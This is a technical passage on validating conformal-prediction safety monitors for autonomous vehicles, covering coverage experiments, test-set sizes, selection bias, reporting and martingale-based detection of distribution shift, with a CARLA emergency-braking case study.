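A coverage figure of 95 per cent can come from two experiments. In the first, the engineer draws a new calibration set for every trial, computes C from it and checks one new trajectory. The share of trials that succeed estimates marginal coverage, which tests whether the method and its code work as the theory predicts. In the second, she computes C once and checks it on many new trajectories. This measures calibration-conditional coverage, the coverage the installed monitor will have.

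Lindemann and colleagues ran both experiments in their robot-navigation example. Their 500 trials with fresh calibration sets, described earlier, gave average coverage between 94.7 and 96.3 per cent for K = 100, 500 and 1,000. These averages don't show how much coverage varies between calibration sets, so 100 recordings look as good as 1,000. For the second experiment, they tested each calibration set on 500 new cases and plotted the resulting coverages. The Beta law gives the expected spread of such a plot at a target of 95 per cent (own calculation).

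| K | Standard deviation of true coverage | Standard deviation of coverage measured on 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 500 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |

With K calibration cases and J test cases, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about √(δ(1−δ)(1/K + 1/J)). Increasing J gives a more precise estimate of the monitor's actual coverage, but only increasing K tends to bring that coverage closer to the target.

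The first experiment takes K + 1 new trajectories per trial, or about half a million for 500 trials with K = 1,000, so it is practical only in a simulator. Engineers with real recordings usually shuffle one collection many times and split it into calibration and test parts. But *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) points out that shuffling makes any dataset exchangeable. By the rank argument, the average over all splits is exactly p/(K+1) for any collection of distinct scores, even one that mixes summer and winter driving. Shuffled splits can therefore expose a programming error, such as a forgotten infinite entry, but not a difference between the recordings and driving after deployment. Calibrating on recordings made before July and testing on later ones is a much harder test.

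### How many test trajectories

Suppose an installed monitor covers 95 of 100 test trajectories. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true coverage reasonably compatible with this count, here 88.7 to 98.4 per cent. If the true coverage were 88.7 per cent, the probability of 95 or more successes would be 2.5 per cent; if it were 98.4 per cent, the probability of 95 or fewer would be 2.5 per cent. The monitor may therefore miss as many as one trajectory in nine or as few as one in sixty. With this much uncertainty, the 92 and 98 successes out of 100 in the CARLA tests by Lindemann and colleagues are weak evidence that one monitor had better coverage than the other.

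The table shows how the interval narrows with more test trajectories if the monitor covers 95 per cent of them each time (own calculation).

| Test trajectories | Compatible true coverage |
|---|---|
| 100 | 88.7 to 98.4% |
| 500 | 92.7 to 96.7% |
| 1,000 | 93.5 to 96.3% |
| 10,000 | 94.6 to 95.4% |

A reviewer who has to accept or reject the monitor can distinguish 95 per cent coverage from 90 by testing 300 trajectories and accepting the monitor if it misses at most 21. A monitor with 95 per cent coverage then fails with probability 4.9 per cent, and one with 90 per cent passes with probability 4.6 per cent. With 100 trajectories and a limit of seven misses, these probabilities rise to 13 and 21 per cent. Distinguishing 95 per cent from 94 with both probabilities near 5 per cent takes about 5,600 trajectories (own calculation).

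The trajectories must be independent, so 300 windows from ten drives don't count as 300 trajectories. The reviewer must also fix the number of runs in advance. Otherwise the supplier could keep adding runs until the count looks acceptable, which would give a poor monitor several chances to pass.

### Results that look better than they are

Choosing the network, the score or the weights on the calibration set can lower coverage, as in the earlier example with twenty networks. In *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024) attribute the loss to selection bias. If the twenty networks are equally good and their errors are independent, the one with the smallest C has an average coverage of about 90 per cent for K = 100 and 93.6 per cent for K = 1,000, against a target of 95 per cent (own calculation). The networks' errors on the same recordings are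 usually correlated, which makes the loss smaller.

This error shows up as a drop in coverage on recordings that played no part in any design decision. A reviewer can also ask how many versions the engineer tried, and on which data. Setting aside a separate set of recordings for choosing between versions avoids the problem, but leaves fewer recordings for other uses. Liang and colleagues offer methods that keep a guarantee without the extra split.

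An engineer may also adjust δ after seeing the result, either raising it until a flight counts as "safe" or lowering it as far as the verdict allows to report a higher confidence. According to *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023), the guarantee no longer holds once δ depends on the data. One remedy is to choose δ on a third dataset. Another is to use a bound that holds for all thresholds at once. With probability at least 1 − β, the true coverage of every threshold is at least the share of calibration scores at or below it, minus the square-root correction √(ln(1/β)/(2K)). With K = 1,000 and β = 0.01, a threshold that covers 99 per cent of the calibration scores has a true coverage of at least 94.2 per cent, even if the engineer picked it after seeing the scores (own calculation).

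The bound does not help if someone picks a new δ for each flight after seeing its forecast, because the threshold then depends on the flight it is supposed to cover. A reviewer should be suspicious if δ varies between verdicts or has an odd value such as 0.048.

Test runs with almost no violations make a monitor look better than it is, because even one that never warns is then almost always right. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses at most 5 per cent of violations, a test needs at least 59 runs with a violation, and the monitor must catch all of them. If 2 per cent of runs contain a violation, collecting 59 takes about 2,950 runs on average (own calculation). A test report that omits the number of violations can't support any claim about how many the monitor misses.

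A coverage figure also means little without the size of the regions. The test report should give the share of infinite regions and the median size of all regions, because an average over only the finite regions doesn't show how often the monitor returned an infinite one.

### What to report

Two hypothetical monitors have the same overall coverage. Both were tested on the same 1,000 runs, of which 100 were turns and 40 violated the safety requirement.

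| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 95% | 95% |
| Coverage in turns | 59% | 93% |
| Radius after 0.5 and 2 seconds | 0.3 and 1.5 m | 0.6 and 3.0 m |
| Runs with a "safe" verdict | 930 | 600 |
| Missed dangers | 20 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| False alarms | 50 of 960 | 364 of 960 |
| Violations among "safe" verdicts | 2.2% | 0.7% |

Both monitors give a false "safe" in fewer than 5 per cent of all runs, so they also meet the bound that calibration guarantees for verdicts. But A misses half the dangers, and B raises a false alarm in more than a third of the safe runs. Neither is fit for use in a car, but the first row alone doesn't show this.

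The test results should list the prediction region's radius at each forecast step, next to a length that matters on the road, such as lane width. If the radius varies with the situation, the engineer can also group the test runs by radius and compute coverage in each group. Low coverage among the smallest regions means the monitor is overconfident where its forecasts look most precise.

Each of these figures needs its own interval because the groups are much smaller than the whole test. If a monitor covers 19 of 20 turns, its true coverage on turns may be from 75 to 99.9 per cent (own calculation).

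### Betting against exchangeability

A monitor can pass all these tests and still fail when conditions change. A *conformal test martingale* checks during operation whether new scores still look exchangeable with the old ones. Its value is the capital of a gambler who bets against exchangeability, so a large value is evidence that the scores are no longer exchangeable.

After each outcome, the procedure computes the new score's p-value as in calibration, but ranks the score among all those so far, breaking ties at random. If the scores are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on small p-values, which indicate unusually large errors. A simple bet multiplies her capital by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 raises it by 40 per cent and one of 0.9 lowers it by 40 per cent.

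The average factor is 1 under exchangeability, so the game is fair. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. An engineer who raises the alarm at a capital of 100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. The gambler may base bets only on past p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that a martingale based on the full data sequence would almost surely stay constant under exchangeability, and so could detect nothing.

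If every new error falls among the largest fifth, the capital grows by about 40 per cent each time and reaches 100 after 14 outcomes. Mild changes take much longer to detect. In the earlier example, where the error's standard deviation grows from 3 to 3.5 metres, even the best fixed bet of this kind needs roughly 300 outcomes (own calculation).

The choice of score also affects how soon the alarm comes. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then applied them to red wines. With a small neural network, the alarm came after a median of 55 red wines when the score was the signed error and 88 when it was the absolute error. With support-vector regression, the delays were 156 and 720. A signed score such as ρ̂ − ρ may therefore reveal a change sooner than a distance does.

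If nothing changes, the gambler slowly loses her capital. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, her median capital after a million exchangeable outcomes was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, so she could hardly recover in time to report a later change. The *CUSUM* procedure solves this by comparing her capital with its lowest earlier value and raising the alarm when the ratio reaches c. The procedure will eventually raise false alarms, but the expected wait for the first is at least c outcomes.

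### A braking system in the rain

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) tests martingales on an emergency-braking system in CARLA. One network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a second network brakes the car from an initial speed of 90 to 100 kilometres an hour. The training images contained only light rain, up to 20 on a scale of 100. In 92 of 200 test episodes, the rain rose above that level during the approach. In one of these episodes, the error in the estimated distance reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

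The detector's score measures how strange an image is, not how wrong the distance estimate is. In one version, another network maps familiar images close to a central point, and the score is the squared distance from that point. Using the p-values of the last ten images and the stricter of two thresholds, the detector raised no false alarms in the 108 episodes with light rain and raised an alarm in all of the other 92. The average delay was 17.8 images, or 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 95 kilometres an hour travels about 23 metres (own calculation).

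Ville's inequality doesn't guarantee these good results, because successive images are correlated and the capital would keep growing even in unchanged weather. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore use only a short window of images, and they acknowledge that its p-values may not be independent. They found the thresholds by a search, apparently on the same 200 episodes. Even without that problem, zero false alarms in 108 episodes would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.7 per cent (own calculation, at 95 per cent confidence).

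In a second test, lines painted on the road misled a steering network. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69, because an unusual input doesn't always lead to a bad output.

Using one score per independent drive restores the guarantee for a trajectory monitor, but the monitor can raise an alarm only after several drives. A fleet can pool its drives to shorten the wait. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in shuffled batches, so that irrelevant ordering within a batch doesn't count as a change. A vehicle that must react within a second still needs a window detector, and the engineer needs to measure its false-alarm rate on separate runs.

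### What an alarm should trigger

Cai and Koutsoukos intend an alarm inside the vehicle to trigger a switch to a different controller or to human supervision. If the alarm is for the fleet, the engineer should stop quoting the 1 − δ guarantee and find out what has changed.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary martingale can raise an alarm over a harmless change, even one that improves coverage, such as easier cases becoming more common. The paper's martingale reweights the calibration data to account for a mild covariate shift and raises an alarm only if the reweighted scores still look wrong. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the system has probably met situations too different from its recordings. If only the reweighted martingale does, the same situations now have different outcomes, as when drivers start to leave smaller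 gaps.

Counting misses would avoid most alarms about harmless changes, but it takes longer to detect harmful ones. On three datasets with a harmful change, a sequential test of the miss rate needed three to five times as many observations as the martingales, with the same 1 per cent limit on false alarms.

If the change is harmful, the engineer needs a new calibration set from the new conditions. She can decide how far back the set may go by running a martingale backwards from the newest recordings and stopping where it detects a change. This adapts an idea that Vovk and colleagues propose for retraining. She then needs to test the new threshold on later drives.

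The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, since a change may be too small or too recent to detect. The check also becomes hard to interpret if the predictor keeps learning in operation, because an update to the network can change its errors while the traffic stays the same. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how useful exchangeability is as a premise when the monitored learner produces the scores. To test whether the traffic has changed, the engineer should run the martingale on a frozen copy of the predictor.
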